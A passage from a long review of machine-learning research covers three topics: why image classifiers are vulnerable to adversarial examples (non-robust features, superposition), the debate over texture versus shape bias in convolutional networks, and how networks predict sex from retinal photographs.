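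The same idea explains transfer, where adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar brittle features, so a change that reverses those features should affect both. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

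### Why vulnerability depends on a human standard

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They reason that people decide which changes to a picture count as small, and choose changes that leave the picture looking the same to them. Ordinary training does not include that standard.

They make this precise for two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. The best classifier measures distance relative to how much the data naturally vary in each direction, while the attacker's limit uses plain distance, which treats all directions alike. In the invented example, a shift of 0.1 is the same plain distance for both cues, but it is a tenth of a standard deviation for A and five standard deviations for B. Vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the two measures. They prove that, for a given total amount of variation, vulnerability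 is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions. In the same model, adversarial training still learns the correct class averages but overestimates the variation in the narrow directions. It therefore gives cues like B less weight, which in effect adds a preference that is not in the data.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in the A and B example applies to those cues but not to every case. Ilyas and colleagues also construct a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training still produces a brittle one.

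Their account implies that cleaning up explanations, such as the saliency maps in the previous section, until people find them meaningful may hide features that the network uses. If a network depends on patterns that mean nothing to people, no explanation of it can be both readable and accurate, and fixing this would require changing how the network is trained.

### The objections of 2019

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of comments and replies that the online journal Distill published in August 2019. Three of the objections concern whether the experiment with wrong labels shows what it seems to.

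Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unmodified pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the ordinary test pictures. The labels were another network's mistakes. If a network classifies a frog as a cat, the frog probably has something cat-like about it, and thousands of such errors together show what that network treats as a cat. Wallace regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as another case of one network learning from another's outputs, which researchers call distillation. On this reading, the photographs only carry information about the first network to the second.

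Wallace's objection has a good reply. The second network can have a different design from the first, so the perturbations cannot be passing on a copy of the first network's parameters. They must be passing on some feature of pictures. In the fixed-rule set the visible content is misleading, so whatever the second network learns about cats has to come through the perturbation. Distillation is a fair name for this process, but the distilled knowledge still has to work on ordinary photographs, which is what Ilyas and colleagues wanted to establish. The objection is stronger against the claim that these features are patterns in the data, because the perturbation contains what one trained network uses to recognise a cat, and another learner might have used something else.

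The second objection is that a perturbation towards "cat" may also make the picture's robust features very slightly more cat-like, an effect called leakage. With random targets, the robust features start out unrelated to the label, so even this slight change creates a small correlation, which a network can amplify if it holds across a large training set. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, and Ilyas and colleagues report his finding that it can account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. The fixed rule guards against leakage because the robust features there point strongly to the original class, and a slight leak would have to outweigh them. The lower figures in the bottom row of the table are therefore safer evidence than the higher figures from the random version.

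Goh raised another problem with the definition in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). A robust, predictive feature can be added to a quantity that is unrelated to the label but changes greatly when the pixels are slightly altered. The sum still correlates with the label because of the predictive feature, and an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the unrelated quantity. The sum therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, though it contains no hidden predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such mixtures but answer that these could not have produced their results. They argue that an attacker would alter only the meaningless part, so a network trained on the perturbed pictures would learn nothing that worked on ordinary ones.

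Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not work through predictive features. He searched for perturbations that fool one network while other, identically trained networks still give the correct label. He found them, and a network trained on the perturbed pictures with their wrong labels did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with targets set by a fixed rule, compared with the 62.0% and 33.4% they had obtained with ordinary perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had never claimed that every adversarial example works through predictive features, and they added a footnote to say so. But their paper's title suggests that broader claim, and Nakkiran's result rules it out.

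### Do the features survive another training method?

A more fundamental challenge came four years later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that the original experiments used only one kind of training, in which the network sees labels throughout. A meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training pictures can also produce correct classifications under such training. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under other methods too, and they tried three that do not use labels:

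- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of a picture;
- diffusion, in which it removes artificial noise.

They built robust and non-robust versions of the training images, trained a network on each version with each of four methods, and then fitted a linear classifier to the representations it learned. The score for each method is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images, and the overall score is the lowest of the four. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. In the original work, with labelled training alone, the two had scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, robust features scored 0.672 and non-robust features no more than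 0.134.

Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning cues that work only within one training method.

This result shows that the features are much less general than an animal's outline, which every method picks up, but not that they fail to predict the label. A network that fills in missing patches gains little from a pattern too faint to affect how the patch looks, so it may discard the pattern even if it correlates strongly with the label. The features also differ from a planted pattern, which is absent from ordinary test pictures. A network that had learned only a planted pattern would fail on those pictures, but the networks in the 2019 experiment did well on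 them. The features also do not fit the working definition of a shortcut, which concerns a change in the conditions of use, because Li and colleagues changed the learner, not the photographs.

They also challenged the other half of the original work. They tested networks trained on robustified pictures with a stronger attack program and found them much less robust than the adversarially trained networks used to make those pictures. In the same test, networks trained on the pictures without labels had almost no robustness. They take this as a sign that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust.

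Crawford and colleagues found the same gap but explain it differently. They took a network that had trained on robustified pictures and used its summaries to build another set of pictures. These resembled the pictures from the ordinary network, not those from the robust one, so the brittle features had come back. A robust network may detect a dog by combining many small cues that are each brittle, and a new network that trains on its pictures in the ordinary way can pick out those cues again. On this view, a network's features depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on the pictures themselves.

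### Pieces of familiar patterns

If brittle features are pieces of robust ones, they may be less alien than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, which suggests that brittle features respond to things like a dog's nose, describes a direct test. Like Ilyas and colleagues, the researchers trained networks on perturbed pictures with wrong labels, so that only non-robust features were useful. But they tested the networks on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature responded to separate patterns, the networks would have done no better than chance.

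On CIFAR-10, networks from the random-target version scored between 21% and 23% on test pictures built from adversarially trained networks, where guessing gives 10%. Networks from the fixed-rule version, the control for leakage, scored between 11% and 14%. On a nine-class set, where guessing gives 11%, the fixed-rule networks scored between 22% and 24%. These scores are modest, and the CIFAR-10 control is barely above chance, but they suggest that at least some brittle features respond to parts of the patterns people recognise and are not unrelated accidents of how the photographs were collected. A perturbation can still look like noise, since an attacker needs to disturb only the small parts that matter to the network.

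### Interference between overlapping features

Unlike the accounts so far, a newer explanation does not require an attack to change real evidence in the picture. At any layer, a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, and many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. The image network ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes from a layer of that size, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

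Overlap causes interference. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The second term is contamination from other features, and it vanishes only if their directions are at right angles to vⱼ. Few features are active at once in an ordinary picture, so the contamination stays small. But if 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the "cat" reading, or 0.5 in total. The attacker can do this without making the picture more cat-like at all.

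Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this idea in a toy network that is trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features the network packs in. Across 30 networks trained with different levels of feature rarity, vulnerability to attack generally rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where features were arranged in exactly opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In the reported comparison, toy networks trained without it had about twice as much interference on average.

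Evidence from a real image network, ResNet-18, is less direct, since nobody can yet measure or control its superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, programs that try to separate a layer's numbers into distinct features, on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the network. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of the adversarially trained versions more accurately, as expected if those layers contained less superposition. Adversarial pictures also activated more of the extracted features than ordinary pictures did, with 2.8 times as many in the last stage under a strong attack. Both results fit the theory, but reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of superposition, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may have other causes.

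Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the right answer even after an attack. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. They counted an attack as successful only if the network changed its answer and the correct answer stayed the same. For a network that encodes inputs with a matrix W and reads class j along direction wⱼ, the most effective small change for pushing class j towards class k is proportional to

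Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

so the overlaps between directions determine how much the attacker should change each input. The perturbations that a standard attack program found agreed closely with this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 is what random changes gave. When the network had as many dimensions as classes and no need for overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

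They also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, each training run arranged the classes differently, and attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When classes tended to occur together in a regular pattern, all runs arranged them in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98% of the time. Two networks can therefore share a weakness without sharing a hidden cue, because the data led them to store features in the same way.

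How much of this happens in image classifiers is uncertain. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output of a vision transformer and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target. For the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. Strong regularisation, a training technique that discourages large parameters, could reduce a wide layer to few effective dimensions and raise the correlation to 0.79. So the mechanism operates in real classifiers when this layer has few effective dimensions, but when it has many, overlaps there explain little of the attack's structure. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that their account complements that of Ilyas and colleagues.

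### Can both accounts be true?

The two explanations differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the data, in which the classes differ along the feature by only a small distance, as with cue B. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to everything relevant and brittle in one that does not. A single network could have both weaknesses, and two papers from 2026 investigate how they relate.

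Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. He used the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and made 30 features strong (scale 6.0) and 70 weak (scale 0.2). After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity he tried. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

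The experiment's design largely guarantees this result. The attack was a tenth of the average input's length, or around 1 unit or more, which is several times the largest value a weak feature can take. The network also reconstructs inputs instead of predicting labels, so "non-robust" here means "faint", not "predictive but brittle". Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation. It shows that the two accounts can both be true, but leaves open whether they are in a network that classifies photographs.

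Crawford and colleagues instead sort individual adversarial examples into two kinds. For each example, they measure how differently four other networks, identical except for their random starting point, classify the original and altered pictures. They divide this difference by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks respond as if the picture had really changed class. A value near 0 means the attack worked only on its target, which they call an adversarial bug.

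Weak attacks produced many bugs. At a limit of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.10, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Adversarial examples designed not to transfer were also less stable than ordinary ones. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, they kept their wrong label 3.9% of the time and mostly went back to the correct one, while ordinary adversarial examples kept theirs 95.1% of the time.

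They also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameter settings that perform about as well when changed slightly, cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change an attacker needed to sway the other networks as well stayed at about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 in adversarially trained networks.

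Crawford and colleagues take agreement among networks as a sign that the attack has altered a feature of the data. The toy results on transfer weaken that inference, because networks that arrange their features alike will also agree about an attack that works purely by interference. Crawford and colleagues' stronger evidence is the training test, in which a new network learned to classify ordinary pictures from transferable adversarial examples but not from non-transferable ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could explain even this result, since an attack would activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they do not test this.

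### Do people respond to the same patterns?

If adversarial perturbations exploited only the way networks store features, they should not affect people's judgments. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed perturbations to fool several networks at once and showed the pictures to people for a fraction of a second. The perturbations made people more likely to choose the wrong class. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could guess better than chance which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Many of those images were visibly odd patterns rather than photographs with a hidden change, so the result is limited evidence about faint features.

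Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. The effect on people is slight compared with the effect on a network, but it suggests that some of these perturbations contain a little of the information people also use, and that invisibility to humans can be a matter of degree.

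### What belongs to the data and what to the network

The experiment with fixed wrong labels has held up best. Other researchers have repeated it, and leakage does not explain its result. Even if the experiment is a form of distillation, the result still depends on something in ordinary photographs that correlates with the correct labels. In that sense, the patterns are predictive, at least within the datasets the researchers used.

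It is less clear what the patterns are. They may be faint regularities that exist whether or not any network learns them, fragments of noses and whiskers, or combinations that only a network with a certain design and training method would form. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that they could also be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the data and the way the network processes them. A feature's correlation with the label can come from the data while its brittleness comes from the network. Researchers could test how often this happens by repeating the wrong-label experiment in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues. They know how much real evidence each input in that task contains, so they could see whether a second network learns anything from interference alone.

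## Do image classifiers rely on texture, and would that be a shortcut?

Most adversarial perturbations are too faint for people to see, but networks may also differ from people in how they use visible cues. Texture is the best-studied example. People can see an elephant's wrinkled skin or a cat's fur, but they recognise both animals mainly by shape. A well-known experiment suggested that many networks rely on texture instead.

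Most of this research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture and combine the results over larger and larger areas. CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled overall shapes, but did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and leave out the texture. Findings like these did not fit the common view that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

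### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, with both sets divided evenly among 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. The texture for an animal was typically a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

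They merged these pictures with style transfer, a program that adjusts pixels until a trained network responds to the picture in a chosen way. Suppose that a layer of this network gives feature i the value Fᵢₘ at position m. The program summarises texture as

Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ, summed over all positions m

G records how strongly two features occur together but not where they occur, so it describes a cat's fur but not its outline. The program changes the pixels until G matches the texture picture, while keeping the network's responses at each position close to those for the object picture. This can produce a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

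Ten people looked at 1,280 merged pictures for a fifth of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers then calculated a score that later work calls shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
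| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The score leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), the answers from their own ResNet-50 matched the texture for 48.4% of the merged pictures, the shape for 11.7% and neither for the remaining 40%.

All four networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To find out whether the design of a CNN forces it to use texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the design allows a network to rely on either shape or texture.

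Geirhos and colleagues also tested how well a network can classify images from texture alone. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones. They suggested that networks trained on ImageNet may be taking a "shortcut", since training does little to make them learn anything else if texture is enough.

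### What training contributes

Hermann and colleagues trained networks directly on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, some to report the shape and others the texture. One set used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This suggests that the preference for texture comes mainly from ImageNet training rather than from the networks' design.

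Part of the cause was that developers usually train a network on random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it. A small crop cuts up the outline of an object but leaves its texture intact. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of experiments, they kept random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. Together these changes raised shape bias to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, while accuracy on sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

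Networks that classified images by texture still kept information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and these identified the shape in 77.9% of the merged pictures and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The final layers then lost some of the shape information. Tsoy and Konstantinov's retraining experiments similarly showed that earlier layers held information that the output did not use.

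Newer CNNs have a higher shape bias on the cue-conflict test but still favor texture. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) report a shape bias of 18.1% for ResNet-101, 34.8% for a large ConvNeXt and 45.6% for RegNetY in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. They also cite several studies that found a higher shape bias in vision transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture, than in CNNs.

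### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test does not measure what people thought it measured. A texture made of many clocks contains small clock shapes, so a network that answers "clock" may be responding to those shapes. Style transfer also spreads the texture across the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the object does. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

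Their broader objection is that a forced choice reveals a preference, which can differ from reliance. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict, yet depend mostly on the other in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

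Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw at most one version of each photograph and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
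| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Breaking up local shape reduced performance the most, both for people and for every network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The basic and modern versions of ResNet-50 share a design, so the large difference between them must come from training. EfficientNet also had an elaborate training procedure but remained very sensitive to shuffling, so such training does not always help. CLIP came closest to people on most measures.

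Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet. As a control, the researchers drew the edges from a shuffled picture over the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, these lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54.0%, while full shuffling cut it to 6.9%, so the artificial edges explain only part of the damage. Modern training often includes erasing or replacing patches of a picture, which resembles shuffling, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped some of the newer networks.

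### How far the results conflict

The basic ResNet-50 still depends on texture more than people do, though it depends even more on local shape. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the network's by about 20%. Shuffling the small squares reduced the network's accuracy about three times as much as people's.

The ranking of the two cues is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers removed more shape than texture. In their measurements on ImageNet photographs, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt performance more, but it would also have blurred more edges.

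Heinert and colleagues separated the cues differently and got almost the opposite result. To make the shape version of a picture, they let colours spread along edges but hardly across them until most of the texture had gone. To make the texture version, they divided the picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture. ResNet-101 classified 32.6% of the shape versions and 84.8% of the texture versions correctly. The basic ResNet-50 in the other study had kept 79.5% of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 27.6% with shuffled squares.

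The two studies used different networks and pictures, so their methods may not explain the whole reversal. But the cue that appears to be a network's main one evidently depends on how, and how thoroughly, researchers remove the others. Heinert and colleagues find that CNNs lean towards texture and transformers are nearly balanced, but their new score has a similar limitation. It divides each network's accuracy on shape and on texture by the average for all 43 classifiers in the study, so a score below one half means that a network leans more towards texture than the group does, not necessarily that it relies more on texture than on shape.

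The number of classes also affects how much a network needs texture. It can tell a dog from a truck without using the texture of the coat, but may need that texture to tell one retriever from another. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy after texture smoothing and 24% after shuffling. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, guacamole and zebras, which depended unusually little on local shape, while the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the American alligator depended unusually heavily on texture.

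### Can people use the texture?

Texture bias, where it exists, is mainly a difference in how much weight people and networks give to texture, which both can detect. Participants in the original study recognised almost all of the pure texture pictures.

But when Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shapes in the merged pictures and answer by texture, those people still mostly chose the shape. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the same data that they named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. Shape may have been too hard to ignore in a picture shown so briefly. The texture may also have been less clear to people than to networks, since style transfer uses a CNN's features to determine which aspects of a texture to preserve.

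Some independent evidence suggests that networks and people group textures differently. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed the matrix G for 5,640 texture pictures in 12 CNNs. They used a program to sort the pictures into 47 groups by similarity, then compared these groups with 47 categories that people had assigned, such as "striped" and "woven". The best network's groups shared about 2.7 bits of information with the human categories, compared with about 5.5 for a perfect match. The comparison may understate the agreement, because it relies on one clustering method and on categories taken from English adjectives. Still, people may not be able to perceive everything that a network's texture features capture.

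### When texture is the right cue

Burgert and colleagues also compared ordinary photographs with medical images and pictures taken from above by aircraft or satellites. They used ResNet-50 with the same basic training and five datasets from each field. Because the datasets differ in their number of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and performance on the original pictures as 1:

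relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

Networks for ordinary photographs performed worst when shuffling destroyed local shape. Those for aerial pictures declined much more than the others when the researchers smoothed the texture, which makes sense because farmland and housing look like repeating patterns from above. Medical networks generally depended more on colour, although texture also mattered for tissue slides and blood cells, and colour could not matter for chest X-rays, which are grey. The network for retinal photographs was right only 57.5% of the time even on unaltered pictures, so we can learn little from it about which cues a good classifier would use.

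A preference for shape or texture can greatly reduce a network's accuracy if it doesn't suit the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, still describe texture bias as inherent in convolutional design, despite the earlier retraining results, but they also tested when a shape bias helps. They compared a standard network with one whose filters covered wider areas, which favours overall shape, and retrained only the final layer of each for a new task. The shape-biased network was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches and 2.1 points more on silhouettes, but its accuracy on dog breeds was 45.0%, compared with 71.5% for the standard network.

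By the working definition, texture is a shortcut only for uses where it stops predicting the label. It would be a shortcut for a classifier that learns from photographs and then has to recognise sketches, but a legitimate cue for one that identifies crops from the air. Geirhos and colleagues had a more practical reason to worry about texture, because their shape-trained network was more robust to noise and most other distortions, though not to blur. However, Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that repainting the training pictures can improve robustness even if shape bias is not the cause.

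A mismatch with human habits therefore does not show that a network has learned a shortcut. Neither does a suppression test, which measures only how much the network relies on a feature. For example, the colour of a tissue slide depends on both the disease and the laboratory's stain. A network that fails on greyscale slides could be relying on colour differences from either source, and only testing it on slides from laboratories with different stains would show which.

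## How do networks tell sex from a retinal photograph, and can people learn the cue?

People can see texture even when they give it little weight, but eye specialists did not know of any visible difference between male and female retinas. Poplin and colleagues had set out to estimate the risk of heart disease from retinal photographs, and sex was one of several risk factors they trained their network to predict. Some of the others had known effects on the eye, such as high blood pressure, which damages the retinal vessels. Sex had no such known effect, yet the network predicted it with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for smoking. According to Korot and colleagues, such a prediction had been inconceivable to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas.

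Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find which parts of the image the networks used to predict sex. Three ophthalmologists who did not know the purpose of the maps examined 100 of them. They agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases, the blood vessels in 71% and non-specific areas in 50%. These results narrow down the location without identifying a feature. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks trained separately, so the ten networks whose averaged predictions reached 0.97 may have used something else.

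### Does the cue appear in other eyes?

Korot and colleagues trained their network on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. (Their abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs, but their tables show that it is the number of people.) The network's AUC was 0.93 on photographs that UK Biobank took later. Its lower accuracy on the outside photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital was almost entirely due to diseased eyes. It was right in 85.4% of the 144 photographs without disease at the fovea, but in only 69.4% of the 108 with it.

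Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters to the prediction. This is plausible, but disease could also lower accuracy by changing other parts of the retina, or because the network had probably seen few diseased eyes, as people in UK Biobank were generally healthy. Age does not seem to explain the difference, since it had no detectable effect on accuracy in this sample. The result for healthy eyes suggests that the cue does not depend on how one study took its photographs, although the margin of error is about six percentage points. Both sets of photographs also came from Britain and from the same make of camera, and because the data were anonymous, some people may have been in both.

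Other groups trained new networks on different populations. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs from a Swiss eye clinic, without excluding any for poor quality or eye disease. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.80. It rose to 0.90 with optical coherence tomography, which scans the layers of the retina in cross-section, and to 0.95 when those scans were of healthy eyes.

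*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied 9,956 adults in Singapore. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.87 from single photographs and 0.94 from all of a person's photographs combined. For photographs centred on the optic disc, it was 0.91 in Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 in Indian participants. Accuracy was lower in older people in both this study and the Swiss one.

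Each of these groups trained a network from scratch. Their results therefore show that retinal photographs from Switzerland and Singapore also contain information about sex, but they don't show that the information is the same or that a network trained in one country would work in another. Only the Moorfields test applied an already trained network to new data.

### Measurements that eye doctors already had

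A group in Japan built the regression described earlier, which used only 112 eyes and predicted the sex of young adults from known retinal measurements with an AUC of 0.78. The researchers later took 42 such measurements in 1,653 healthy eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima and reached an AUC of 0.80. On average, women's optic discs were more oval, their vessels ran closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc was greener.

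No single measurement separated the sexes well. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, which followed 109 schoolchildren, only five of 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls at age 11.5, and the sexes overlapped even on those five. A regression combining measurements still reached an AUC of 0.73, because many weak measurements can add up to a fairly good prediction.

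Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, responded to the first Japanese study by starting their search for cues with a neural network. The network identified sex correctly in 82.9% of test photographs from UK Biobank. They then covered small areas of 120 photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the region around the optic disc strongly affected the output in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the area around the fovea, did so in about half.

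They then marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs to test whether the size or shape of these structures, or the distance between them, separated the sexes. The distributions for men and women largely overlapped. After looking through hundreds of photographs the network had classified correctly, they settled on the angles between vessels, much as the Japanese group had. They found no difference in colour, but their image processing had evened out colour, so this does not count against the Japanese result.

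Dieck and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on a patchy pattern among the light-sensitive cells. Women might have this pattern because they usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random. People with Turner syndrome who have only one X chromosome cannot have the pattern, so a network that relied on it should not classify them as female. The network classified 33 of their 36 photographs as female.

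There are two main criticisms of the Japanese approach. One is that the first study compared about 40 measurements on the same eyes without correcting for the number of comparisons, and 40 tests at the usual threshold will produce about two false positives by chance. This weakens the list of individual differences more than it weakens the AUC, which the researchers calculated by predicting each eye from a regression fitted to all the others. The other is that the measurements came from clinical knowledge, so they may be real differences between men and women that the networks do not use.

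### Fourteen hypotheses from one network

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) made both criticisms in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* and proposed a different procedure. They drew guesses from pictures of a network's behaviour, then tested them on photographs that were new to the network.

The network was trained on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital, far fewer than the 1.8 million that Poplin and colleagues used. The AUC was 0.66 on held-out photographs from the public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver. An identical network trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

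The researchers based their hypotheses on saliency maps and altered photographs. The saliency maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. To make the altered photographs, a program changed images until the network classified them as strongly male or strongly female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. In the "female" versions, the optic discs faded. The researchers formed two general hypotheses, that vessels and optic discs are more prominent in men, and turned them into 14 measurable predictions.

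They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs from Vancouver and then retested the successful ones on another 400. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation.

| Prediction for men, compared with women | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
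| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
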